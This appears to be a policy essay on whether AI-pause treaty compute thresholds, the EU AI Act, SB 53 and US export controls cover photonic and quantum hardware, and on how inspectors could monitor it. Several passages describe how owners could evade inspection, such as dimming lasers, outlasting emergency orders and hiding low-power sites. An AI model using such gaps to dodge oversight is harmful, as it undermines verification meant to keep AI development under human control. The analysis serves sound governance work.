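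Operations are easy to count for an optical array with a clock, but harder to count for Microsoft's prototype, in which the signal circulates until it settles. An answer needs nine passes, or about 4,600 operations, but the team's recording time is long enough for 320 passes, or 164,000 operations. A sensible rule would count the nine passes, because a digital computer running the same model would need only those.

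Bit length, the other factor in TPP, could mean at least three things for an analog device. It could be the length of the digital numbers the device accepts, which is 16 bits for Q.ANT's card. It could be the precision that remains after noise, which was 6.22 bits for LightIN. This measure better reflects the device's physics but is easy to manipulate, since an owner could dim the laser during an inspection to lower the measured TPP. Or it could be a number fixed by law, which is cruder but leaves nothing to dispute.

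For qubits, every way of counting gives absurd results. If each of the 2,415 two-qubit operations in IBM's experiment counts once, the total is trivial. If each counts as a change to all 2^70 amplitudes, the total is

2,415 × 1.2 × 10^21 = 2.9 × 10^24

This is almost three times the treaty's ceiling, for a computation that took 15 minutes. The experiment would not break the treaty, because it was not a training run. If someone did train a model on a quantum computer, the run would count as training under the treaty, but the treaty provides no way to measure its size.

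Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, describe a similar problem with neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by signalling in short pulses, and conclude that compute thresholds cannot be applied to them. That conclusion is too strong for their main example, IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model with 3 billion parameters using 4-bit integers. An inspector could count those operations, although they are not floating-point ones. The same is true of most photonic processors, so the term "floating-point" in a legal definition is a bigger problem than the fact that these processors use light.

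### The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and American export controls

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so carries extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. It defines these as any mathematical operations or assignments involving floating-point numbers, which it describes as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. The brightness of a light beam is not a number of this kind. A regulator could argue that an optical multiplication still "involves" floating-point numbers if its inputs started out in that format, but a developer who converted them to integers beforehand would have a good defence.

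The loophole could be large. In a 64 × 64 array, light performs 128 operations for each output, and electronics then need about one addition to combine it with other arrays' outputs. If only the electronic additions counted, a run of 10^25 operations would register as about 8 × 10^22. Under a pause with the same wording, a run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 would register as about 8 × 10^21, below the level at which monitoring begins.

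The Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training fell below the threshold. The Commission can also revise the threshold by delegated act, which does not need full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note. It can change the number and the accompanying benchmarks this way, but not the definition of a floating-point operation. Lowering the number to cover optical training would also cover many smaller models trained on electronic chips.

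California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety practices of frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This wording covers integer arithmetic, but an analog multiplication is arguably neither an integer nor a floating-point operation. A court might still treat the phrase as a unit of measurement that can be applied to analog computation, much as horsepower is applied to engines. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

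Ordinary software progress already lets some frontier models fall below thresholds of this size. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A pause set at 10^26 FLOP would therefore have missed much of the frontier in 2026, even without new hardware.

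American export controls define hardware rather than training runs. Since October 2023, the entry for advanced chips, 3A090, has referred to integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units". It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is also high enough. Lightmatter's processor is below both thresholds. If a T100's optical core is not a digital processing unit, only its electronics count towards its TPP. At 0.2 petaOPS and 16 bits, they have a TPP of 3,200, so whether 3A090 applies would depend on the size of the dies.

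The first version of the entry, from October 2022, suited photonics better. It had a separate line for analog units that multiplied their trillions of operations a second by 8, whatever their actual precision. The 2023 revision dropped that line, but the line is still a useful precedent for setting a fixed bit length by law.

Quantum computers have had their own entry, 4A906, since September 2024. Whether a machine is covered depends on its number of working physical qubits and the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is covered if that error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. For 100 to 199 qubits, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and from 2,000 qubits the entry applies whatever the error rate. Helios, with 98 qubits and an error rate of about 8 in 10,000, is not covered, but it would be with two more qubits at the same error rate. These criteria are a workable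 way to identify advanced quantum computers, but they don't show whether those computers can train AI models.

| Text | Photonic processor | Hybrid of photonic and electronic chips | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, AI chips | Depends on the process and on whether a package is one chip | Electronic part certainly, optical part possibly | Supporting chips only |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, but the Commission can designate the model | Electronic operations certainly, optical ones disputed | Classical operations only, with the same power to designate |
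| SB 53 | Disputed | Electronic operations certainly, optical ones disputed | Classical operations only |
| US chip entry since 2023 | Probably only its digital parts | Digital parts | Supporting chips only |
| US quantum entry | No | No | Yes, by qubits and error rate |

### An equivalence rule or a list

The least disruptive revision is an equivalence rule, which counts the operations a digital computer would need for the same training procedure. A training run would then count as the same number of FLOP on any hardware. Inspectors would need to know the model's size, the amount of data and the training method, but they would not have to decide how many operations a photonic chip performs.

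The rule works for photonic processors because they mostly carry out procedures that also run on digital chips, but it fails for quantum computers, which are meant to avoid those procedures. If a quantum algorithm produced in a day what would take an electronic computer 10^40 operations, the equivalent count would give no indication of how capable the model was.

Peak operations can also overstate what a machine can do when its memory is too slow. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest measuring operations per memory access and the bandwidth between processors, but only as secondary checks, because they think these measures are too complex and variable to trigger a pause. That seems right for photonic chips too. A simple capacity limit would determine whether a T100 needs inspection, and an inspector could then use these measurements to help decide whether it deserves an exemption.

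The other quick option is a list of covered devices that regulators update. They could add a type of quantum computer as soon as someone finds a way to train AI on it, without converting qubits into FLOP. The draft treaty already provides most of the procedure for such updates. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of its technical body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves them.

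That emergency power does not cover the definition of an AI chip. The technical body can propose a new definition, but only through the ordinary procedure. Lowering the size of a covered cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to one would not help in the meantime, because a device that is not an AI chip may add nothing to the total. An emergency order also lapses after only 30 days if either government withholds approval, so the owner of a T100 in the middle of a 49-day run could stop when the order arrived and finish after it lapsed.

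### A cap on measured ability

A limit on what models can do would avoid hardware definitions, and perplexity could help set one. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and should not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

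Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each token, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, natural logarithms give

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92

A lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know which ones. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November and wanted the conditions for passing the first limit to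 focus on how well people can monitor the models (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test data, perplexity does not correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

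Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focuses on that last weakness in his reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used. The ability score in those figures is Anthropic's internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

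| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also argues, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

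His figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against using it in place of FLOP, because a FLOP limit on pretraining would have the same blind spot. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports the personal view of a staff member at the evaluation group METR, who considered perplexity a much better measure than computation alone because so much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently. It also warns that scores are hard to compare when text is split into tokens in different ways.

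A loss limit can cover photonic and quantum hardware because the same test applies to any model that predicts text, whatever hardware trained it. A developer can also watch the loss during training and stop at the limit. But analog noise could make a model predict less accurately on an optical processor than an identical copy would on a digital chip, so the test would have to use a standard digital machine.

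A more basic difficulty is that inspectors can test only the models they know about, whereas they can find chips and buildings before a forbidden run ends. An ability cap could replace FLOP limits for companies that cooperate, but a pause would still need hardware definitions to catch those that don't.

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer a compromise in which regulators keep the compute threshold but adjust it using broad tests of ability. If developers once needed 10^24 FLOP to match a given model and now need 3 × 10^23, the ceiling falls to 3 × 10^23. Epoch AI already combines its capabilities index with data on training computation to estimate the contribution of better software. The same comparison could expose a faulty rule for counting operations. If models trained on photonic hardware kept scoring well above what their declared FLOP predicted, regulators would have reason to suspect that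 the rule was missing some operations.

### A ban on hardware research

To keep the definitions from becoming outdated, Article VIII of the draft treaty also restricts research on better ways to make AI-relevant chips or their components, and on the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments monitor and report, and prohibited work, which members may not conduct, fund, teach or publish.

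Scher and colleagues say the main reason to restrict chip design is that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide, because it would use less electricity for the same performance. Intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, where the chips alone draw 7 megawatts. Based on the T100's projected figures, 84 T100s would supply the same nominal capacity with 84 to 168 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent new chipmaking methods that inspectors could not track.

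The wording is both too narrow and too broad for photonics. The ban on better designs refers to "AI chips", so it might not cover a photonic processor made on a 90-nanometre production line. The ban on better fabrication refers to AI-relevant components, which could include a modulator designed for telephone and internet traffic. Neither ban clearly covers qubits, but Article VIII separately restricts training methods that would dramatically reduce the computation needed. That would include a quantum training algorithm, even if no machine could yet run it.

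A ban would have considerable drawbacks. The drafters estimate that relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, although only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. They counted staff at companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia, but none at specialist photonic or quantum companies. Covering photonic and quantum hardware would bring in university laboratories and makers of telecommunications equipment, lasers and sensors. A ban would also stop improvements to the energy use of the AI services that the pause still allows.

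Such secrecy has precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted information on nuclear weapons from the moment anyone created it, even in private industry. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The pause's drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend theirs as necessary. They suggest monitoring semiconductor companies rather than individuals, since a small group could not build an advanced factory. That reasoning is weaker for photonics, where small teams already design and test working chips.

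A narrower rule would allow research on optical components and quantum algorithms but control work on complete photonic processors for AI. Developers would have to report any design with a projected capacity above one H100-equivalent before building it. This would give regulators the warning they need to update a list, with much less harm to science than a general ban. The case for a ban is even weaker for quantum computers, because no suitable training algorithm exists.

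### A sample clause tested on three machines

The following clause combines an equivalence rule with a list that regulators can update. The draft treaty's limits on memory and bandwidth would still apply.

> 1. A covered cluster is one or more devices, of any material or manufacturing process, that someone could configure to train or run AI models and that together exceed a TPP of 253,184.
> 2. Every multiplication or addition counts towards TPP, whether a device performs it with electronic, optical or other signals. The bit length of an analog operation is 8.
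> 3. The size of a training run is the number of operations that a digital computer would need for the same training procedure.
> 4. The owner of a quantum computer that can run a million reliable operations on at least 100 logical qubits must declare it. If the technical body finds that such a machine could train AI models, it may set limits and require monitoring.
> 5. Equipment that only carries or redirects data has no TPP.
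> 6. The technical body may exempt a type of device for one year if tests show that it cannot help perform a training step, alone or with other hardware.

The table applies the clause to a T100 as projected, a full Lightmatter rack connected to 15 H100s, and a quantum computer of the size QuEra plans for Libra, with an assumed 12 H100s to correct its errors.

| Machine | H100-equivalents under the draft's wording | Under the sample clause |
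|---|---|---|
| One T100 | 0.2 to 475, depending on the reading | 238, covered |
| 64 Lightmatter processors and 15 H100s | 15 or 19.2, depending on whether a package is one chip | 17.1, covered |
| 256 logical qubits and 12 H100s | 12, not covered | 12, not covered, but the owner must declare the quantum computer |

The T100's result is deliberately high, because counting its 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones doubles its TPP. The chip may also be useless for training. Neurophos could ask for an exemption, but it expects customers to use the T100 alongside Nvidia chips, so the tests would have to include that combination. Without an exemption, the owner could still run AI services on the machine in a declared facility, the same condition that already applies to anyone with two Rubin chips.

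The Lightmatter rack contributes only 2.1 H100-equivalents, but that puts the hybrid over the limit. The fixed bit length halves the rack's count because Lightmatter rates its processor at 16 bits. An owner could get back under the limit by removing two H100s, as the owner of an all-electronic cluster could.

The owner declares the quantum computer, and its 12 H100s count like any others. No one has to invent a FLOP rating for the machine. If someone later discovers a workable training method, the technical body will already know where the machine is and can act under the fourth paragraph without renegotiating the treaty.

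## Monitoring production of the new hardware

A definition that covers photonic processors is of little use unless inspectors can find out who makes them. The memory and electronics in a photonic processor need some of the same factories as electronic chips, but many older plants could make the optical part that does the arithmetic.

### Why inspectors can follow today's AI chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both sit on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC makes most of the logic dies with the smallest features, using ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC also has 90% of the capacity for the packaging step that joins logic to memory, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Semiconductor Engineering. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

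AI chips are easier to identify at some of these stages than at others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and PCs need them too. The same four companies took 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging by late 2025 and nearly all the HBM. An inspector counting HBM at a memory plant would therefore be counting parts almost entirely for AI chips, while an inspector at a logic plant would have to separate AI chips from phone processors.

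Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. If inspectors noticed undeclared production at either stage, they would have two to four months to act before the first chips shipped.

Article VI of the draft treaty covers all these stages, plus testing and assembly. Owners would have to announce transfers 14 days ahead, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production, so that no country builds up a stock of chips and then leaves the agreement. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The notes on If Anyone Builds It, a website with a companion version of the treaty, explain that equipment gets stricter treatment because a chip is useful for a few years,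 but a factory can keep producing for many more.

Scher and colleagues use the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as their main precedent. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh the larger vehicles that left and X-ray some of them. A missile is easier to recognise than an AI chip, whose function is hard to tell from the outside. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written yet. In their notes, they suggest identifying current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplying circuits. A photonic processor multiplies matrices in its optics, so it could lack those circuits.

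Production monitoring also misses hardware shipped before the monitoring began. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, before new American controls restricted such sales. At five stacks per chip, as in an H100, that could supply 1.4 million chips, if the stacks were fast enough. Companies that expected a pause would have the same reason to stock up.

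### The parts of a photonic processor

| Part | Does it depend on today's bottlenecks? | How hard is it to replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Optical die | No. Older plants can print it | Easy |
| Lasers | No. They come from plants that supply telecommunications | Moderate |
| Modulator material | No. Silicon, lithium niobate and indium phosphide all work | Moderate |
| Converters and control chip | Partly. Finer circuits save energy, but older ones work | Moderate |
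| Fast memory | Yes, on three companies | Hard |
| Packaging | Partly. TSMC leads, but other companies can join optical and electronic dies | Moderate to hard |

Optical dies are the clearest gap. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made some on a commercial "220 nm" platform, according to EIN Presswire's *High-Density Integrated Photonic Convolution* (2026). The 220 nm is the thickness of the silicon layer, not a chip generation, so an inspector should not compare it with the draft treaty's 28-nanometre threshold. The same university runs a pilot plant in Wuxi, which announced its first six-inch wafers in June 2025, according to the trade site All About Industries. Neither the commercial platform nor the pilot plant needs EUV machines.

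Lasers usually come from a separate plant, because silicon emits light very poorly. A system from Xidian University, for example, pairs a silicon chip that does the multiplications with an indium phosphide chip that holds 16 lasers (EIN Presswire's *Hardware-aware lightweight photonic spiking neural network for pattern classification* (2026)). All About Industries reports that Chinese companies have only about 4% of the market for particularly fast laser chips. A shortage of these chips would not necessarily stop production, because in most photonic processors the modulators do the fast switching and the laser only has to shine steadily. Chinese manufacturers already have about 42% of the world's capacity for thin-film lithium niobate, one of the best modulator materials.

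The control electronics need finer printing than the optics, though not necessarily EUV. Lightmatter's processor, the best photonic one measured, uses control chips made on a 12-nanometre process, a generation that predates EUV production, so a company could build it without an EUV machine. But anyone trying to avoid EUV today would do better with an old electronic design such as Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made without EUV. The A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second equal 0.32 H100s, about five times Lightmatter's 0.066.

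Memory is the strongest remaining bottleneck. An H100's HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes a second and one channel of ordinary server memory delivers about 45 gigabytes a second, so matching the HBM would take about 75 channels, while a large server processor has 12. Graphics memory is faster, but the same three companies dominate that market too. The supply of ordinary memory is becoming less concentrated. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT had 10% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

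Inspectors could use deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to find photonic processors but not to estimate their computing capacity. Neurophos's planned T100 would carry 768 gigabytes of HBM, as much as 9.6 H100s, but its rated performance equals that of 119 H100s. An inspector who inferred computing capacity from memory would underestimate it by a factor of about 12.

Packaging joins separate chips into a working processor. Lightelligence's next model, PACE 3, combines a photonic chip and an electronic one. By August 2026, the company had received the photonic chip from the factory and sent off the design of the electronic chip, according to Shanghai Xizhi Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) (Xizhi is Lightelligence's Chinese name). Lightelligence's founder, Shen Yichen, calls the joint packaging of photonics and electronics a key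 bottleneck for China's industry in Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Shanghai takes the lead'* (2026). This bottleneck could help inspectors, but it may not last as long as ASML's monopoly because several companies are trying to acquire the necessary skill.

Simply declaring photonic processors to be AI chips would also extend the draft treaty's equipment rules, which cover anything used to fabricate, test or package AI chips. If an older plant could make optical dies for AI, selling it an ordinary etching machine might need the agreement of the United States and China. To avoid this, the annex would have to limit the equipment rules to parts that are hard to replace and rely on counting for the others.

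### The parts of a quantum computer

The main kinds of quantum computer share few parts, so an inspector could not monitor production of all of them by watching a single factory or supplier.

| Type | Parts that are hard to get | What else uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting (IBM, Google) | Dilution refrigerators, helium-3, qubit chips | Low-temperature physics |
| Trapped ions (Quantinuum) | Trap chips, precisely tuned lasers | Atomic clocks, physics research |
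| Neutral atoms (QuEra) | Powerful, precisely tuned lasers | Atomic clocks, physics research |
| Photonic (PsiQuantum) | Very low-loss optical chips, single-photon detectors | Telecommunications, sensing |

Superconducting machines have the most promising bottleneck for monitoring. They work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and the refrigerators that reach this temperature need helium-3, a rare form of helium. Nearly all of it comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments keep for nuclear weapons and that some reactors produce as a by-product. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a kilogram yields about 55 grams of helium-3 in the first year. That is roughly 400 litres, enough for 13 refrigerators if each takes 30 litres. Governments could track a supply this small, although many of the refrigerators would go to ordinary physics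 laboratories.

The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, proposed a different bottleneck in 2023: the small number of foundries that work with niobium, a metal common in superconducting circuits. This bottleneck is weaker than helium-3 because many superconducting qubits have aluminium junctions that university clean rooms can make.

Ion and atom machines need neither helium-3 nor a superconducting chip. GlobalFoundries makes optical chips for PsiQuantum and for other customers, and PsiQuantum's detectors work at temperatures that ordinary helium can reach. All four types of machine rely on conventional electronics for control, and the fastest error correction may need AI chips, which inspectors would count anyway. Since no known algorithm would let these machines train a large model, tracking their parts isn't worth the effort for now, and a declaration by the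 owner is enough.

### China's photonic programme under American chip controls

A pause that restricted electronic chips could push investment into hardware it did not list. China is the closest thing to a test of this, because it has faced American controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has no access to EUV machines.

In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the lab will work on chip architectures, optical components, the integration of photonics with silicon, and the necessary algorithms and commercial applications. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to more computing power, but said researchers must overcome fundamental scientific challenges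 before the chips can reach their theoretical performance. According to All About Industries, he also admitted that mature software and algorithms are missing.

In *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, Stan (2026) sees the laboratory as a strategic way around the controls. That is plausible, but it is the journalist's interpretation. The advantages Zou named (bandwidth, latency and energy efficiency) would interest a laboratory in any country.

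Other evidence better supports a link between the controls and China's work on photonics. All About Industries reports that Beijing accelerated its photonics programme after the controls began, and the Wuxi plant dates from 2024. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has spoken of making up for China's lag in conventional chips with "non-Moore approaches", which do not depend on ever smaller transistors. Lightelligence says its optical units are less constrained by the limits of semiconductor processes, according to KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push*. Investors seem to like the idea. The company raised HK$2.5 billion ($323 million) in April 2026, and its shares rose by as much as 408% on the first day of trading (China Daily's *Optical computing firm Lightelligence jumps 400% in HK debut* (2026)).

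The timing weakens the case for substitution. China made photonics a national priority in 2015. Shen founded Lightelligence in 2017 and moved its main operations from Boston to Shanghai in 2020, two years before the controls, citing the local supply chain and early customers. Investors have also funded Neurophos in Texas and Q.ANT in Germany, where companies can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford. Demand for AI computing could explain much of the growth in all three countries.

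Optical computing sales are also small. Lightelligence's optical computing revenue quadrupled to 19.1 million yuan in the first half of 2026, while its optical links brought in 60.7 million. According to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, analysts expect 146 listed Chinese semiconductor companies to earn 1.24 trillion yuan this year. That is about 32,000 times Lightelligence's computing revenue at its current yearly rate. Lightelligence is only one company, but it ships the most optical computing chips in the world. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan puts optical chips at under 0.5% of mainland China's market for AI inference chips and forecasts 20% by 2040. Shen forecasts that silicon photonic chips will grow from under 3% to over 30% of the chips in computing centres within five years, but this forecast does not separate processors from links.

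The products are no substitute for restricted chips either. Lightelligence first used its new PACE 2 machine to run the door-access system at its own offices, and it designed PACE 3 to run large models rather than train them. The most striking Chinese claims come from research groups. The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics reports a peak of 2,560 trillion operations a second for its Meteor-1 chip. Assuming these are 8-bit operations, that equals 1.3 H100s, or about a seventh of a Rubin. Tsinghua University's Taichi-II can reportedly train models entirely with light, but All About Industries considers the claim that it is a thousand times more energy-efficient than the H100 difficult to verify.

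China's main response to the controls has been to copy the equipment it can't buy. It has begun mass-producing its own immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV, for delivery to major chipmakers this year, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at about five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. China also has a prototype EUV machine that produces the right light but no working chips. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, though sources consider 2030 more realistic (TrendForce, 2025). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that losing access gives Chinese companies "a lot more motivation" but that they still have a very long way to go (*ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty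 Low'*, Asianet Newsable, 2026). ASML has reason to stress the first point because it wants to keep selling to China, and the second because it wants to reassure its shareholders.

China's experience therefore modestly supports the idea that restrictions make alternative hardware more attractive, but gives little support to the idea that money would rush into it. A pause could weaken or strengthen this effect. Export controls deny China certain chips but let it train whatever it likes on any hardware it can build. A pause would forbid large training runs on all hardware, so a law-abiding company would gain nothing by switching to photonics, and the Chinese government, which now supports alternative hardware, would be helping to enforce the ban. A company that meant to cheat, however, would have a stronger motive to switch than any Chinese company has now, because inspectors would be tracking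 every electronic chip but might not be counting photonic ones. Four years is also too short a test, since the controls may still have started an industry that will matter in the 2030s.

### Where inspectors could count, and when

The table ranks the points at which an inspector could count machines or parts, starting with the hardest to replace.

| Rank | What to count | Why it is hard or easy to replace | What the count would miss |
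|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV machines | One maker, with no working rival | Anything older machines can print, including optical dies |
| 2 | HBM stacks | Three makers, whose output goes almost entirely to AI | Stockpiles, and processors that need little memory |
| 3 | Advanced logic dies | TSMC makes about 90% | Control chips from older processes |
| 4 | Packaged processors | TSMC leads, but others can do the work | Machines with optics and electronics in separate boxes |
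| 5 | Lasers and modulator wafers | Many suppliers, mostly serving telecommunications | Nearly everything about their final use |
| 6 | Optical dies | Many older plants and some universities | Small batches from private clean rooms |

Inspectors would learn the least about the optical part of a processor from the parts that are hardest to replace. Packaging is probably the best single point to monitor photonic hardware, because the optical array, the electronics and often the memory are all there. An inspector could give each unit a serial number and test its speed before it left the packaging site.

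Optical foundries could add an earlier check. They receive the complete layout of a chip before making it, and the layouts of links and processors look very different. A switch that handles 115.2 terabits a second needs 576 modulators if each carries 200 gigabits, while Lightmatter's processor has 65,536 cells in four square arrays. If foundries reported any design with a large array of that kind, inspectors would never have to examine the ordinary orders. Inspectors would learn very little from counting dies, because most of the dies these foundries make are for links, and a single large data centre can use hundreds of thousands of transceivers.

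The faster each unit is, the fewer an inspector can safely miss. Performing 10^24 operations in 90 days would take about 3,900 processors like Lightmatter's, running at half their rated speed. An order of that size would be hard to overlook. A single T100 would do the same work in 49 days if it met its design figures and could train with 4-bit numbers.

The main argument for registering a new type of accelerator before volume production is that many units could otherwise ship before regulators decide how to count them. Suppose Neurophos shipped 1,000 T100s in its first year and regulators needed 120 days after the first delivery to make that decision. By then, 329 would have left the factory, with a nominal capacity of 39,000 H100-equivalents. Their low power draw would make them hard to find.

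A registration would list the projected speed in each number format, the memory, the factory that makes each die and the company that assembles the dies. It would also specify where the serial number goes and how inspectors test a unit. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, which lowers owners' costs. Photonics companies have not yet built large factories, so they could still plan for inspection cheaply.

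Registration would require start-ups to disclose designs that competitors want, and a rule that covered every experimental chip would leave regulators processing large amounts of paperwork about devices with 24 weights. A threshold of one H100-equivalent, the same as for research on new designs, would exempt almost everything built so far. Companies should have to register a design above that threshold when they send it to a foundry, because the first batch of engineering samples of a processor as fast as the T100 could already be enough for a forbidden run.

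## Finding sites and verifying what the hardware is doing

Governments would have to find the buildings where any machines missed by production monitoring are running. At declared sites, inspectors would also have to check what the machines are doing, and most of their methods are designed for digital electronics.

### How governments find large sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100s is conspicuous mainly because of its cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that it produces about 10 megawatts of heat, including heat from the rest of each server as well as the chips. Removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual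 from above. A data centre with 1,000 H100s needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and hotels also have. An installation of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The draft treaty estimates that intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which fits this pattern. A test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite also fits it. In that test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their own figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research. A site would be harder to find if its owner deliberately hid it, and they think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

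Heat also shows up in infrared images. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. They rate satellite detection as ready within a year, but doubt that it could distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so inspectors would have to visit in person. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every site with an unusually high power draw, including aluminium smelters, in case one hides a data centre. Burying the power lines would do little to hide a site, because satellites could see the digging.

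Governments would start with the largest sites. Under the draft's timetable, they would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 could take two years, although the treaty's text allows only 120 days for all of them.

### What more efficient hardware would hide

Because these methods detect power and heat, the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is really an estimate for a site of several megawatts. Counting only the chips,

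10,000 × 700 watts = 7 megawatts

Suppose light takes over work that used half of this energy and does it with a tenth of the energy. The site then draws

3.5 + 3.5 / 10 = 3.85 megawatts

That is as much as 5,500 H100s use, so the site would be only somewhat harder to find. If Neurophos's projections for its T100 held, each chip would count as 119 H100-equivalents, so 84 chips would supply the same nominal capacity and draw 84 to 168 kilowatts. Their capacity would put them on the first day of the draft's timetable, but their power draw would make them look like a site due on day 100. If they could train at the projected speed, they would finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 14 hours.

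| Hardware supplying 10,000 H100-equivalents | Number of processors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor, as built | 151,000 | 12 MW |
| H100 | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| H100-class machine with half its energy use cut tenfold | – | 3.85 MW |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,140 | 1.1–2.3 MW |
| Neurophos T100, as projected | 84 | 0.08–0.17 MW |

The evidence so far supports none of the power savings from photonic computing. Lightmatter's processor, the best one measured, would make the site easier to find. The 3.85-megawatt case is a reasonable assumption for a successful hybrid machine, but nobody has built one. Neurophos's T100 is still only a projection, and XPU.pub points out that the company has not explained how its chips would work together. A hidden site would need many of them to do so.

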